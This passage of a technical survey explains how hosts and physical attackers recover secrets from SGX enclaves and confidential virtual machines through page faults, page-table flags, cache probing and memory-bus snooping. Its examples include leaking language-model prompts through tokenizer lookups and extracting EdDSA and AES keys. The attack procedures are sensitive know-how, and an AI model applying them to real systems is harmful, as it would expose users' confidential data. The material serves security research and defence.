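# Side-channel attacks on hardware enclaves through page tables and memory buses, and what they mean for model weights and inputs

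## What an enclave hides and what it leaves visible

A hardware enclave is a region of memory and execution that a processor shields from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. It lets people run a program on a computer that somebody else owns and could tamper with. A hospital might analyse patients' scans in a public cloud this way, and a law firm might use a language model on rented servers to process confidential documents. Enclaves are one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), and cloud companies sell services based on TEEs as "confidential computing". In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC, cited in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), 18% of organisations already ran confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

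The processor encrypts the program's data in memory but does not hide which addresses the program reads and writes. That sequence of addresses, the program's access pattern, often depends on the data. For example, a program that looks up a word in a table has to read the address where that word is stored. Someone who records enough of the pattern can sometimes work out the data without decrypting anything. Researchers demonstrated this on Intel's enclaves in 2015. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed how to recover most of the text that users had sent to a language model inside an encrypted virtual machine.

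### What SGX isolates

Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, is a set of instructions that Intel added to its processors to protect part of a single running program. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) is the fullest public account of the original design. The processor sets aside a range of memory and blocks all access to it from outside an enclave, including access by the operating system, a hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) or a device such as a network card. That range contains a pool of pages, blocks of 4,096 bytes each, which hold the enclaves' code and data.

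Access checks work only within the chip. The main memory, or DRAM, sits on separate modules that anyone with physical access to the machine can reach, so the processor also encrypts each block of enclave data before sending it out. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) explains that the original encryption engine added an authentication tag to every block and kept a tree of version numbers with its top inside the chip, which stopped an attacker from putting back an old copy. This design limited the size of enclave memory, which reached at most 93.5 MB on Intel processors at that time. Newer server processors use a simpler scheme. Intel's technical paper on its memory protections (2026) describes encrypting everything on the external memory bus with AES-XTS, a standard cipher mode, while data inside the chip, including the caches, stays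 in plain text.

Under SGX, the operating system still manages the computer, although SGX's designers assume it is hostile. It loads the enclave's initial code, chooses which pages of protected memory the enclave gets, decides when it runs, and handles interrupts. When an interrupt or fault occurs while enclave code is running, the processor saves the registers inside the enclave and fills them with synthetic values before handing over control. The operating system can therefore stop an enclave at any time without seeing what it was calculating. If a missing page caused the fault, the operating system learns which page, because it has to supply it, but the processor blanks the lowest 12 bits of the reported address to hide the exact position within the page.

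Attestation gives a remote user evidence that the enclave exists. While the operating system loads the enclave, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of its contents. The processor later signs this hash with a key specific to that chip, and the manufacturer certifies the key. The user checks that the hash matches the program she expects. In the same exchange, she and the enclave agree on an encryption key. She sends her data only after both steps.

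Two features of this procedure help an attacker later. The operating system loaded the initial contents, so the host normally knows the program and lacks only the data. The signature certifies which code is running, but it does not show that the code's memory accesses are independent of the user's secrets.

### From a program's address to a memory chip

Programs use virtual addresses. The processor translates each one into a physical address, which is a location in the machine's memory, using page tables that the operating system maintains. It translates addresses by page, and a page holds 2<sup>12</sup> bytes, so the lowest 12 bits of an address stay the same and the processor uses the upper bits to find the physical page. On the 64-bit Intel processors that Costan and Devadas describe, the upper 36 bits form four groups of nine, and each group selects one of 512 entries at one level of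 a four-level tree of page tables.

Each entry in the tree holds an address and a few flags. If the "present" flag is off, the processor stops the translation and raises a page fault. The processor sets the "accessed" flag when it reads an entry, and the "dirty" flag when the program writes to the page. Operating systems use all three to manage memory, mainly to decide which pages they can move to disk when memory runs short. The host controls the page tables that an SGX enclave runs on, so a hostile operating system can use the same flags to track which pages the enclave accesses.

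Walking the tree for every access would be slow, so each processor core keeps recent translations in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When a translation is in the TLB, the core uses it without walking the tree or setting an accessed flag. However, the host can empty the TLB, and in normal operation it must do so after changing a page table.

Caches hold copies of recently used memory, much as the TLB holds recently used translations, in 64-byte units called lines. In the mid-2010s processors that Costan and Devadas tabulate, an access takes 4 cycles in the first-level cache, 40 to 75 cycles in the third-level cache, and about 60 nanoseconds in DRAM. Caches satisfy 90% to 99% of a typical program's accesses. All programs on the chip share the third-level cache, so one program's activity changes how long another's accesses take. The access checks still prevent anyone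 else from reading an enclave's data out of the cache, but they do not hide whether a given line is there.

When no cache holds the data it needs, the processor sends a request to DRAM over the memory bus. The data on the bus is encrypted, but the processor has to send the address in the clear because a standard memory module has no circuitry for decrypting it. Lee, Jung and colleagues point out that addresses are exposed under AMD's memory encryption as well as Intel's.

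### Confidential virtual machines and protected GPUs

With SGX, developers must separate the sensitive part of a program from the rest. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) makes this unnecessary by shielding a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and applications, from the host.

Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions, or TDX. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes its main parts. Each protected machine has its own encryption key, which only the processor can access, and the processor encrypts data one cache line at a time as it leaves the chip. To give the machine memory or run it, the hypervisor has to go through the TDX Module, which is software that Intel signs and the hardware protects.

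A virtual machine translates addresses in two stages. The guest's own page tables turn a virtual address into a "guest-physical" one, and a second set of tables turns that into a physical address. Under TDX, the module keeps the second set, so the hypervisor cannot edit an entry directly as an SGX host can. Its reads of private memory return a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. But Hornetz and colleagues stress that the hypervisor still schedules the guest, manages its memory through the module, can identify which physical page backs each guest page, and shares the processor's caches with it.

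AMD built its equivalent in three generations. SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory, SEV-ES adds encryption of the processor registers, and SEV-SNP adds integrity protection through a table that records the owner of each page. The hypervisor still controls the second-stage page tables under SEV-SNP, so it can withdraw permissions from a page and receive a fault the next time the guest accesses it.

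Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors, and Nvidia has extended the protected area to them, starting with its H100. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the H100's high-bandwidth memory as trusted because it sits in the same package as the processor, without the socket and exposed bus that connect ordinary server DRAM to its processor.

### A confidential model-serving system

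The same paper describes how these parts work together when a cloud company serves a language model confidentially. The user's device checks the attestation and sends the prompt over an encrypted channel that ends inside a confidential virtual machine on an ordinary server processor. There, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. In the common byte-pair method, the tokenizer starts with single characters and repeatedly joins neighbours, looking up every candidate pair in a fixed table of merge rules.

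The token numbers then cross to the graphics processor over a link that both ends encrypt and authenticate. The graphics processor's own memory holds the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the activations, which are the intermediate results for this prompt. The graphics processor computes the reply one token at a time, and the virtual machine turns the token numbers back into text with another table lookup.

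In such a system, the user wants to keep the prompt and the reply from the cloud company, and the model's owner may want to keep the weights from it too. Forough and colleagues describe how attestation serves both, because the holder of a secret releases it only after verifying the code and the platform. They also warn that a boundary around one component does not automatically protect the others. The tokenizer is the weak spot here because it handles the user's raw text on a processor whose page management, caches and memory sockets the host can reach, and the text determines which memory addresses the tokenizer accesses.

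### Who can watch, and how closely

A side channel is any observable effect of a program's execution that depends on a secret. Time, power consumption and sound can all be side channels, but this report covers memory addresses and, in some cases, repetitions in the ciphertext. Whether a program leaks depends on what the attacker can observe. For example, two prompts might produce different memory access patterns that visit the same pages in the same order. An attacker who can record only pages could not tell the prompts apart, but one who can record accesses at a finer resolution could.

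A host that watches pages needs the least equipment of the observers, only control of the operating system or hypervisor. For an access at address *a*, it learns the page number, ⌊*a*/4,096⌋. Lee, Jung and colleagues rate the classic form of this attack, which relies on page faults, as noise-free and complete. Its drawbacks are its coarse resolution and the faults, which slow the program and which a defender may detect.

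A host that also probes the caches can narrow an address *a* to its cache line, ⌊*a*/64⌋. In Prime+Probe, a well-known method, the attacker fills part of a shared cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then measures which of that data has become slow to reach because the victim displaced it. Other programs disturb the measurement and it misses some accesses, so the attacker may need to repeat it many times. By also observing pages, the host can learn when the interesting part of the program is running and where to probe. Hornetz and colleagues combine page observation and cache probing in this way against TDX.

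The remaining observer has physical access to the machine and taps the memory bus, for instance with an interposer, a circuit board between a memory module and its socket. Lee, Jung and colleagues suggest that this observer could be an employee of a cloud company, an administrator at an institution, or an owner who wants to extract something from an enclave on their own computer. The attacker can see accesses to individual cache lines without interrupting the program. But a read request reaches the bus only when the data is in none of the caches, and the attacker must first work out how the memory controller distributes physical addresses across the memory chips. In 2016 Costan and Devadas knew of no successful attack that used the address lines of a DRAM bus. Lee, Jung and colleagues reported one against SGX three years later.

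### One lookup

A small calculation shows how much the difference between a page and a line matters. Take a table with one entry for each token in a vocabulary of 128,000, the size that Lee, Wang and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Suppose each entry takes up 64 bytes and the table begins at the start of a page. It then fills 8,192,000 bytes, or exactly 2,000 pages. The program looks up entry 100, counting from zero. That entry starts at byte 6,400, and

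6,400 = (1 × 4,096) + (36 × 64) + 0,

so it occupies line 36 of page 1, again counting from zero.

A host that sees only pages learns that the program touched page 1 of the table, which holds entries 64 to 127. That narrows the candidates from 128,000 to 64. Identifying one of 128,000 equally likely entries takes about 17 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 128,000 ≈ 16.97), and the page number provides about 11 of them (log<sub>2</sub> 2,000 ≈ 10.97). With real text, the guess is easier than 1 in 64, because some of those tokens are far more common than others and the neighbouring tokens constrain the choice.

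The line number supplies the missing 6 bits and identifies the entry. Address translation doesn't change this number, because it lies within the 12 address bits that page tables leave alone, so line 36 of a virtual page is also line 36 of the physical page it maps to. In the first-level cache of the processors that Costan and Devadas describe, these 6 bits determine which of 64 groups of cache slots a line goes into. An attacker who detects activity in group 36 therefore learns the line number, which the page trace lacks, but learns nothing about the page.

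An attacker watching the bus sees which cache line and physical page the program requests for entry 100. If they also control the host, they can look up the corresponding virtual page; otherwise, they have to infer it. If the program had looked up the same entry a moment earlier, the line would probably still be in a cache and no request would appear on the bus.

How much an attacker learns depends on how the program lays out its data. If each entry took 16 bytes, a page would hold 256 entries and a cache line would hold four, so even a perfect record of the cache lines accessed would leave four candidates for each access. Real tokenizers use hash tables, which scatter entries in an order that changes each time the program starts. The attacker then also needs a map from addresses to entries, though the same map works until the process ends.

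### Where the vendors' guarantees stop

The secret in this example is which table entry the program reads. An attacker can learn this from the address, even though every byte in memory stays encrypted. The attacker doesn't need to decrypt the table, because the vocabularies of open models are public.

Hardware makers mostly accept this and exclude it from their guarantees. Hornetz and colleagues note that Intel took some steps in TDX to make such observation harder, but that its threat model excludes side channels from shared caches and similar hardware, leaving developers to assess and mitigate them. Intel refers developers to its guidance on writing software that resists these attacks. There is a case for this division of labour, because the programmer may know which of a program's accesses depend on a secret, and the processor has no way to detect this.

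The promises are even narrower against physical attackers. Intel's technical paper rates the confidentiality of its current memory encryption as full against software attacks but only "partial" against physical ones, because AES-XTS protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext once but not from someone who watches it change. The encryption also does not stop a physical attacker from replaying old memory contents. Intel says in a separate statement that this type of encryption does not protect against attacks with an interposer.

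Costan and Devadas concluded in 2016 that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation. Confidential virtual machines have since made it less obvious that developers must help prevent side-channel leaks. They appeal to customers because existing software can be moved into them unchanged, but few of the people who wrote that software considered an operating system that spies on its own programs. Hornetz and colleagues add that developers have no practical, general-purpose tools for measuring these leaks, let alone closing them.

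## Attacks that force page faults

Each page fault reveals to the host which page a program tried to access, and the host can cause faults on purpose by removing pages that the program is still using. In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado turned this into a method for extracting documents and pictures from protected programs. They use "controlled channel" to mean a side channel that the host creates through its control of the machine, in this case by making pages unavailable.

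Most earlier side-channel attackers had no such powers. They relied on noisy timing measurements, as in Prime+Probe, and had to average them over many runs. They therefore mostly targeted cryptographic keys, which a program uses repeatedly.

A page fault requires no such measurement, because it either occurs or it doesn't. The host also controls the interrupts and other programs that would disturb an ordinary attacker. Xu and colleagues could therefore record every visit to the pages they watched, without noise, in a single run of the victim. The attack thus exposes even data that a program may process only once, such as a letter or a photograph.

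### From a fault to a secret

Xu and colleagues explain the principle with a toy program that calls one function to greet men and another to greet women. If the two functions are on different pages, the host can make both pages inaccessible and learn the user's gender from which page faults next. This also works on data, for example if the program counts male and female logins in two variables on different pages.

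A real attack begins with the program's public code. The attackers look for places where the user's input determines which code runs or which data is used, and they identify the pages that hold that code and data. On the target machine, they find where the program sits in memory and withdraw access to those pages. When the program touches one of them, the processor stops it and starts the host's fault handler. The handler logs the page number, restores access so that the program can continue, and withdraws access to the page it restored previously. Without this last step, the attackers would see only the first visit to each page. The program still produces correct results, and the attackers can analyse the log later on another machine.

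The access checks in SGX do not prevent this because they are applied in addition to the ordinary page-table checks, and an access has to pass both. The host can therefore use the page tables to make an enclave's own accesses fail, even though it cannot use them to get into the enclave.

Because the host learns only the page number, it cannot see which of the many functions on a page the program called. The attackers infer the function from the pages the program accessed earlier. Suppose two functions, *f* and *g*, are both on page 7, but the code that calls *f* is on page 3 and the code that calls *g* is on page 5. The sequence 3, 7 means the program called *f*, and 5, 7 means it called *g*. If page 3 contains calls to both functions, the attackers may have to look one page further back.

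To find these sequences, Xu and colleagues first run the program without protection, where the operating system receives full addresses. Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the address of the *j*-th fault in such a run and *q<sub>j</sub>* = ⌊*p<sub>j</sub>*/4,096⌋ its page number. Wherever the address of interest appears, say as the *t*-th fault, they look for the smallest *k* such that the page sequence

*q<sub>t−k+1</sub>*, …, *q<sub>t</sub>*

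leads to that address every time it occurs in the recorded runs. In their attacks, *k* was usually 2 or 3. To identify an access to a particular piece of data, they use the code pages that the program visited just before it. This guarantees uniqueness only among the runs they recorded, so an input that takes the program down an untested path could produce a false match.

Watching every page would slow the program too much, so the attackers watch only the pages in the chosen sequences and a few others that prevent false matches. If the program sometimes goes from page 3 to page 6 to page 7, an attacker who ignores page 6 would log 3, 7 and wrongly conclude that the program had called *f*. Xu and colleagues search their recordings for such collisions in advance. A single instruction can also need two pages at once. If the handler always withdrew one page before restoring the other, the program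 would never get past such an instruction, so the handler makes both pages available when it detects this case.

### Documents and pictures

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on research prototypes of Haven and InkTag, two systems for running ordinary applications under a hostile operating system. Haven puts a Windows application in an SGX enclave together with the Windows libraries it needs. InkTag protects Linux programs with a trusted hypervisor. The researchers targeted three widely used open-source libraries: FreeType, which draws text; Hunspell, which checks spelling; and libjpeg, which decodes JPEG images. The test text was *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which has 39,719 words.

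FreeType draws each character by following a list of line and curve commands, so its path through the code differs from character to character. The attackers drew every character in advance and chose a small set of code pages on which each character caused a different number of faults. During the attack, they counted the faults between the start and end of each call to the drawing function and looked up the character that matched the count. All ten runs on each system recovered the book without error.

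The attack on Hunspell tracks accesses to data instead of code. Hunspell keeps its dictionary in a hash table, an array in which each position points to a chain of words. To check a word, it calculates a position from the letters, reads the pointer there and follows the chain. It accesses the same pages in the same order as when it added the word to the table at start-up. The dictionary is public and Hunspell loads it in order, so the attackers can record a page sequence for every word while the program starts and recognise the sequences later.

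Different words can share a page-fault sequence, but this is fairly rare because the pointers to the chains of neighbouring words in the dictionary are far apart, even though the chain entries themselves are usually on the same or adjacent pages. On Haven, 75% of the words in Hunspell's American English dictionary had a unique sequence, and no word shared one with more than nine others.

When Hunspell ran on Haven and checked the book, Xu and colleagues identified 64% of the words exactly from the page log alone. They then used a table of common words and two- and three-word phrases to choose between the remaining candidates, which raised the share to 89%. For another 7%, they recovered the word without its prefix or suffix, because Hunspell strips these off when it can't find the full form. The last 4% were missing or wrong, partly because the dictionary lacks many names. In the opening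 paragraph, "Grimm" came out as "grill" and "winged" as "wine", but a reader could still follow the text easily. On InkTag, they recovered 90% of the words exactly.

In libjpeg, the function that reconstructs the pixels fits on one page and calls no other function, so its code pages reveal nothing, but its data accesses depend on the image. A JPEG file describes an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and if a row or column of a block is uniform, the function skips most of the arithmetic and visits the data pages less often. The number of faults therefore indicates how much detail the block contains. The attackers drew one pixel per block, with its brightness set by the fault count, and obtained a small picture that resembles an outline of the original. They tried this on 18 images and report that the important features were easy to identify in most cases. They judged this by eye, whereas the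 figures for text are measured accuracies.

### Keys from cryptographic libraries

Xu and colleagues treated cryptographic code as a possible exception, because some developers had already hardened theirs against cache attacks. In *Preventing Page Faults from Telling Your Secrets* (2016), Shinde, Chua and colleagues examined 24 routines from two widely used libraries, Libgcrypt and OpenSSL. Ten leaked secrets through page faults with both compilers tested. In their attack, the hostile operating system gives the program access to at most three pages at a time, the most that one instruction needs. In ordinary Linux utilities, about one in ten memory accesses crosses to a different page.

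The worst leak was in Libgcrypt's code for EdDSA, a digital signature scheme. Every signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can forge signatures. The code processes the number one bit at a time, with a doubling step for every bit and an extra addition if the bit is 1. The main loop and the addition function occupy different pages, so each 1 adds extra page visits to the log, and the host can read all 512 bits from them.

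AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, leaks because of how its lookup tables lie in memory. Each of Libgcrypt's tables has 256 entries, and in one compiled version two of the four tables crossed a page boundary, with 28 entries on the first page and 228 on the second. In the first round of encryption, the program XORs each key byte with a plaintext byte and uses the result as a table index. If the plaintext is all zeros, the index equals the key byte, so the key bytes 26, 62, 9 and 70 lead to the first, second, first and second page. A lookup on the first page reduces the candidates for that key byte from 256 to 28.

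Shinde and colleagues put the leak at 25 bits of the key. This corresponds to the case in which all eight first-round lookups in the two divided tables land on the smaller part:

8 × log<sub>2</sub>(256/28) ≈ 25.5 bits.

For a random key and a single plaintext, the average would be only about 4 bits. An attacker who can choose plaintexts can collect more, but only by running the encryption more than once.

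A selection of their measurements shows how widely the leaks vary. The two right-hand columns are for the compilers GCC and LLVM.

| Library and routine | Secret, bits | Leaked with GCC, bits | Leaked with LLVM, bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Libgcrypt EdDSA | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Libgcrypt RSA, one of two secret exponents | 2,048 | 1,245 | 1,245 |
| Libgcrypt DSA | 256 | 160 | 160 |
| Libgcrypt AES | 128 to 256 | 25 | 8 |
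| OpenSSL SEED | 128 | 16 | 6 |
| Libgcrypt Tiger | 512 | 4 | 4 |

The vulnerable routines leaked an average of 28% of the secret when compiled with GCC and 26% with LLVM, but few were close to the average. Routines leaked 59% or more where the path through the code depended on the key, as in EdDSA and RSA, and 14% or less where only table lookups depended on it.

Table leaks of this kind depend largely on memory layout. Libgcrypt's Blowfish and OpenSSL's AES leaked nothing because all their secret-dependent accesses stayed within a page, and a different compiler cut the leak from Libgcrypt's AES from 25 bits to 8. Code that leaks nothing in this test may still leak to an attacker who can see cache lines. Shinde and colleagues ran the experiments on PodArch, an emulated system similar to SGX, because SGX hardware was not yet generally available. The compiler determines most of the layout,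 so the page sequences should carry over to real enclaves, but the timings might not.

### The same channel on confidential virtual machines

Under TDX, the hypervisor cannot edit the second-stage page tables, which the TDX Module controls. But to reclaim a page or move a running virtual machine to another computer, the hypervisor must temporarily block the guest's access to some pages. The module therefore accepts requests to block and unblock ranges of guest memory. If the guest touches a blocked page, the processor stops the guest, and the module gives the hypervisor the page's address.

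Google engineers noticed the problem before TDX was generally available. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the Montgomery ladder, a method of calculating with a private key that does the same amount of arithmetic whether a key bit is 0 or 1. This protects the key from an attacker who times the calculation. But if the code for the two cases is on different pages, a host that blocks both pages can read the key bit by bit. The engineers reached this conclusion from Intel's documents and source code, without a TDX machine. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) had a TDX machine for Google's second review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*. They acknowledged the risk of side-channel attacks but left leaks of memory access patterns out of scope, so their review doesn't show whether the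 channel remained open.

Hornetz and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real TDX processors and called it SEPTrace, after the secure extended page tables that the module maintains. The hypervisor blocks the pages it wants to watch, makes the processor discard any old translations for them, and resumes the guest. When the guest first accesses a blocked page, the hypervisor records the address, unblocks the page and lets the guest continue. When the guest accesses another watched page, the hypervisor unblocks that page and blocks the previous one again. The resulting log has the same form as the one Xu and colleagues collected in 2015.

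The hypervisor can also choose how finely it tracks memory accesses. The module manages memory in units of 4 KB or 2 MB, among others, and lets the hypervisor split large units or merge small ones. An attacker who doesn't know where to look can watch 2 MB regions first, find the active ones, and then split only those into 4 KB pages.

TDX makes the log harder to interpret. Under SGX, the log contains the program's virtual page numbers, which the attacker can compare directly with their analysis of the binary. Under TDX, it contains guest-physical page numbers, and only the guest's own page tables show which part of which program occupies each page. The attacker has to rebuild this map, for example by sending their own inputs to the service and noting which pages it accesses. Hornetz and colleagues rebuilt the map for the language-model server from which they recovered users' text.

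Under AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can do all this without going through a trusted module, because it controls the second-stage page tables. SEV-SNP's table of page owners prevents the hypervisor from secretly replacing one guest page with another, but an attacker can observe accesses without replacing pages. According to Hornetz and colleagues, AMD explicitly excludes monitoring page accesses and fault rates from the attacks it protects against.

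Intel's module makes less difference to page tracking than its design suggests, because it blocks pages at the hypervisor's request, while an AMD hypervisor does so directly. Intel could still use the module to restrict these requests. Many virtual machines never move and could do without blocking, but Hornetz and colleagues found no way for a guest to switch it off.

### What the attacker needs to know

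All of these attacks depend on detailed knowledge of the victim's software. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the exact version of each binary, and they studied each library's source code by hand. They expect this analysis to be possible without source code, though more tedious. Such knowledge is fairly easy to get for a widely used open-source library. A private program that its owner sends to the enclave encrypted would be much harder to study.

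The compiler can also remove clues. If it copies a short function into the code that calls it, there is no call to observe, and if it places two functions on the same page, moving between them causes no fault. Xu and colleagues compiled the libraries themselves and wrote simple test programs to run FreeType and libjpeg, rather than attacking finished commercial products. But they used optimisation settings typical of Windows and Linux software, and the attacks still worked.

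The attack can still work under address space layout randomisation, which loads each part of a program at an unpredictable address. Neither Haven nor InkTag used randomisation at the time, so Xu and colleagues tested it on ordinary Windows, with no enclave. Every executable file begins running at a predefined point, and the first two code faults were enough to tell which file was which. They identified every file correctly in all ten runs for each of the three applications. Distances within a file don't change, so once the attacker knows where the file begins, they can adjust the addresses noted earlier. Shuffling the code within each file would be a stronger obstacle, but Xu and colleagues left its benefits and drawbacks to further research.

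Haven revealed the location even more directly. The enclave has to request that the operating system map each region of its memory, and an attacker can recognise a particular library from the lengths and permissions of successive regions. The requests also show when the library loads, so the attacker does not need to interfere with the program before then.

### Slowdown and detection

Page faults take time, and a large attack causes millions of them. Xu and colleagues measured the following running times:

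| Task | Haven, normal → attacked | InkTag, normal → attacked |
|---|---:|---:|
| FreeType, whole book | 5.16 → 19.3 s (3.7×) | 8.72 → 280 s (32×) |
| Hunspell, whole book | 0.12 → 2.94 s (25×) | 0.12 → 11.95 s (100×) |
| libjpeg, 562 KB colour image | 0.08 → 16.77 s (210×) | 0.12 → 42.59 s (355×) |
| libjpeg, 36 KB greyscale image | 0.04 → 0.50 s (12.5×) | 0.014 → 2.84 s (203×) |

The FreeType attack on Haven caused 28.9 million faults, and each took about 490 nanoseconds to handle, which accounts for the extra 14 seconds. A fault on InkTag took about ten times as long because the operating system has to call the hypervisor for every change to the page tables. The Haven figures come from a version without SGX hardware, so they exclude any time SGX would add.

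Xu and colleagues argue that the delay could be small enough to go unnoticed. A real application rarely draws a whole book at once, and drawing 5 KB of text, roughly a screenful, took 0.52 seconds on Haven instead of 0.18. A user who reaches the program over a network might blame the connection. The argument is much weaker for the larger picture, which took almost 17 seconds to decode instead of less than a tenth of a second. The attacker can reduce the risk of being noticed by tracing only the important part of a run, or by stopping when the delay passes a set limit. On InkTag, Hunspell's memory layout was the same in every run, so Xu and colleagues could record it in advance and avoid tracing the dictionary loading. Checking the book's 77-word last chapter then took 0.089 seconds instead of 0.051. Page tracking also caused a noticeable delay on TDX, where the language-model server ran about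 ten times slower than normal while Hornetz and colleagues were locating its data.

The victim could also look for the faults themselves. In the original SGX design, the processor reported faults only to the operating system, so an enclave could not detect them directly. Shinde and colleagues note that a later revision can also pass the details to the enclave, which allows defences that react to unexpected faults or suppress them. Inside a TDX guest, a monitoring program can read the processor's performance counters, and Hornetz and colleagues suggest comparing them with those of a normal run. But an honest host also takes pages away when memory runs short, so a monitor that stops the program at every unexpected fault would sometimes shut down a service that nobody was attacking. Xu and colleagues left open how often this would happen.

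## Attacks without page faults and below page size

Page faults slow a program down, give a defender something to look for, and reveal only a page number. Newer attacks get around all three limits. Some track pages without causing faults. Others still interrupt the program, often more than page-fault attacks do, but reveal which instruction it has reached or which cache line it has used.

By 2017 researchers had proposed several defences that hide page faults from the host. One, T-SGX, runs an enclave's code in short hardware transactions, groups of instructions that the processor either completes or undoes as a whole. A page fault inside a transaction cancels it and passes control to a handler within the enclave, so the operating system never learns the page number. Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues assumed that such a defence worked perfectly and looked for other traces of address translation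 in *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults* (2017).

### Flags and cached page-table entries

When an enclave touches a page whose translation is not in the TLB, the processor reads the host's page tables and sets the page's accessed flag. On a write, it also sets the dirty flag. Van Bulck and colleagues confirmed that SGX processors do this for enclave pages too. The host can clear the flags, let the enclave run, and read them afterwards. If a program updates a counter on one page when a secret bit is 1 and a counter on another page when it is 0, the accessed flags reveal the bit without error. The dirty flag helps when both cases touch the same page. For example, if a program reads a stored value and overwrites it only when it matches an input, the page becomes dirty only when there is a match.

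The processor also leaves a trace in the cache when it reads the page tables, because their entries are in ordinary memory and are cached like other data. With a method called Flush+Reload, the host removes an entry from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read the entry again. A fast read means that the processor has used the entry in the meantime. On the test machine, reading an uncached entry took at least 150 cycles longer. Flush+Reload requires memory that the attacker and the victim both use. The host can't read the enclave's own memory, but it can read the page tables, which the processor uses when the enclave runs. Disabling the flags would therefore not be enough to hide page accesses.

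The cache gives the host a coarser view than the flags. A page-table entry takes up 8 bytes and a cache line holds 64 bytes, so eight neighbouring entries share a line. The host learns only that the program touched one of eight pages, which together span 32 KB of memory. It can't tell reads from writes, and the processor sometimes loads neighbouring lines in advance, which produces false positives.

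### Watching the same page twice

Once the TLB holds a page's translation, further accesses to that page are not recorded in the page tables. The host can still tell whether the program touched a page at all, which is enough if that depends on the secret. But a cryptographic loop visits the same few pages for every bit of a key, so the host has to keep emptying the TLB to see each visit. Under SGX, any interrupt empties it, because the processor clears the TLB whenever execution leaves the enclave.

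Van Bulck and colleagues run a spy program on a second processor core that watches one "trigger" page. When the enclave touches that page, the spy interrupts it and records which of several other pages the enclave has used since the last interrupt. This produces a series of page sets but doesn't reveal the order of visits within each set. Suppose a loop on page 1 calls a doubling function on page 2 for every key bit, and an addition function on page 3 only when the bit is 1. If page 2 is the trigger, the set {1, 3} means the bit was 1, and {1} means it was 0.

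The enclave keeps running until the interrupt arrives. In a test with very fast instructions, it executed about 430 more before an interrupt triggered by the accessed flag stopped it. When the spy repeatedly flushed the page-table entry from the cache, the processor had to fetch the entry from DRAM, which prolonged the instruction that touched the page. The interrupt then arrived before the next instruction began in 99.84% of 10,000 trials.

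Van Bulck and colleagues tried the attack on Libgcrypt's EdDSA code, which Shinde and colleagues had already broken with page faults. Version 1.6.3 of the library included a hardened routine that performed the addition for every bit but copied the result only when the bit was 1. The routine accessed the same 21 code pages for either value, but it accessed the page containing the copy function 126 or 127 times, depending on the bit. This difference was enough to recover all 512 bits. The attack caused about 60,000 interrupts.

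In version 1.7.5 the developers had removed the secret-dependent copy, but the library still used the unhardened routine for the secret number in each signature. The program visited the trigger page 93 times for a 0 and 237 for a 1. The attackers again recovered all 512 bits, with about 40,000 interrupts. Using only the cached page-table entries, they recovered 485 bits from a single run with about 130,000 interrupts. Their software could also indicate where the other 27 bits belonged. If it located all of them correctly, a computer could try every remaining candidate, at most 2<sup>27</sup> (about 134 million). Libgcrypt 1.7.7 includes a patch from Van Bulck and colleagues that protects the secret number.

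### Avoiding the interrupts

T-SGX does not prevent these attacks, because setting a flag does not cause a page fault. It does detect interrupts, because they cancel transactions. But operating systems also cause interrupts in normal use, so T-SGX tolerates up to ten consecutive cancellations for each block of code. Even so, tens of thousands of interrupts are suspicious. Another defence from 2017, Déjà Vu, measures the enclave's running time from within, and Van Bulck and colleagues expected it to detect their attack.

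Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land*, independently developed an attack on the accessed flags and found ways to make it harder to notice. Recovering a 512-bit EdDSA secret took 71,000 interrupts with page faults and 33,000 with accessed flags. Also measuring the time between page visits reduced the number to 1,300. Signing a message caused at least 1,500 interrupts even without an attack, so a monitor that counts interrupts would have trouble noticing the extra ones.

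The timing method works because the doubling function took about 19,700 cycles and the addition function about 27,900. The host measures how long the program takes to return to the watched pages and infers which function it ran, without needing to follow the program through either one. The method can also reveal secrets when a developer puts all the secret-dependent code on one page, as Shinde and colleagues proposed, if the possible code paths take different amounts of time.

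Some attacks need no interrupts. Hyper-threading, Intel's name for running two programs on one core at the same time, makes them share much of the TLB. An attacker can fill it with their own translations and push out the enclave's without interrupting the enclave, so the processor has to read the page tables again. Wang and colleagues tried this while Hunspell checked 100 words, and recovered the exact set of data pages for 88 of them. Hunspell ran 39% slower during the attack.

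Their other experiments on Hunspell and FreeType show how much accuracy an attacker gives up for a faster attack:

| Program and method | Result | Running time compared with normal |
|---|---|---:|
| Hunspell, page faults | 83% of dictionary words have a unique trace | 1,215× |
| Hunspell, accessed flags | 73% of dictionary words have a unique trace | 5.1× |
| FreeType, page faults | all words recovered | 252× |
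| FreeType, accessed flags and timing | 70% of characters recovered | 1.16× |

These measurements come from a real SGX machine. Xu and colleagues had measured a slowdown of only 25× for Hunspell on Haven without SGX hardware. The two tests used different numbers of words, but the gap is large enough to weaken the argument that users might not notice a page-fault attack.

### Finer detail from caches and DRAM

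Keeping secret-dependent code and data on one page is no protection against an attacker who can observe smaller units. Wang and colleagues tested Prime+Probe from one enclave against another on a processor whose third-level cache had 8,192 groups of slots. SGX had reserved 128 MB of memory, so activity in one group could come from

128 MB / 8,192 = 16 KB

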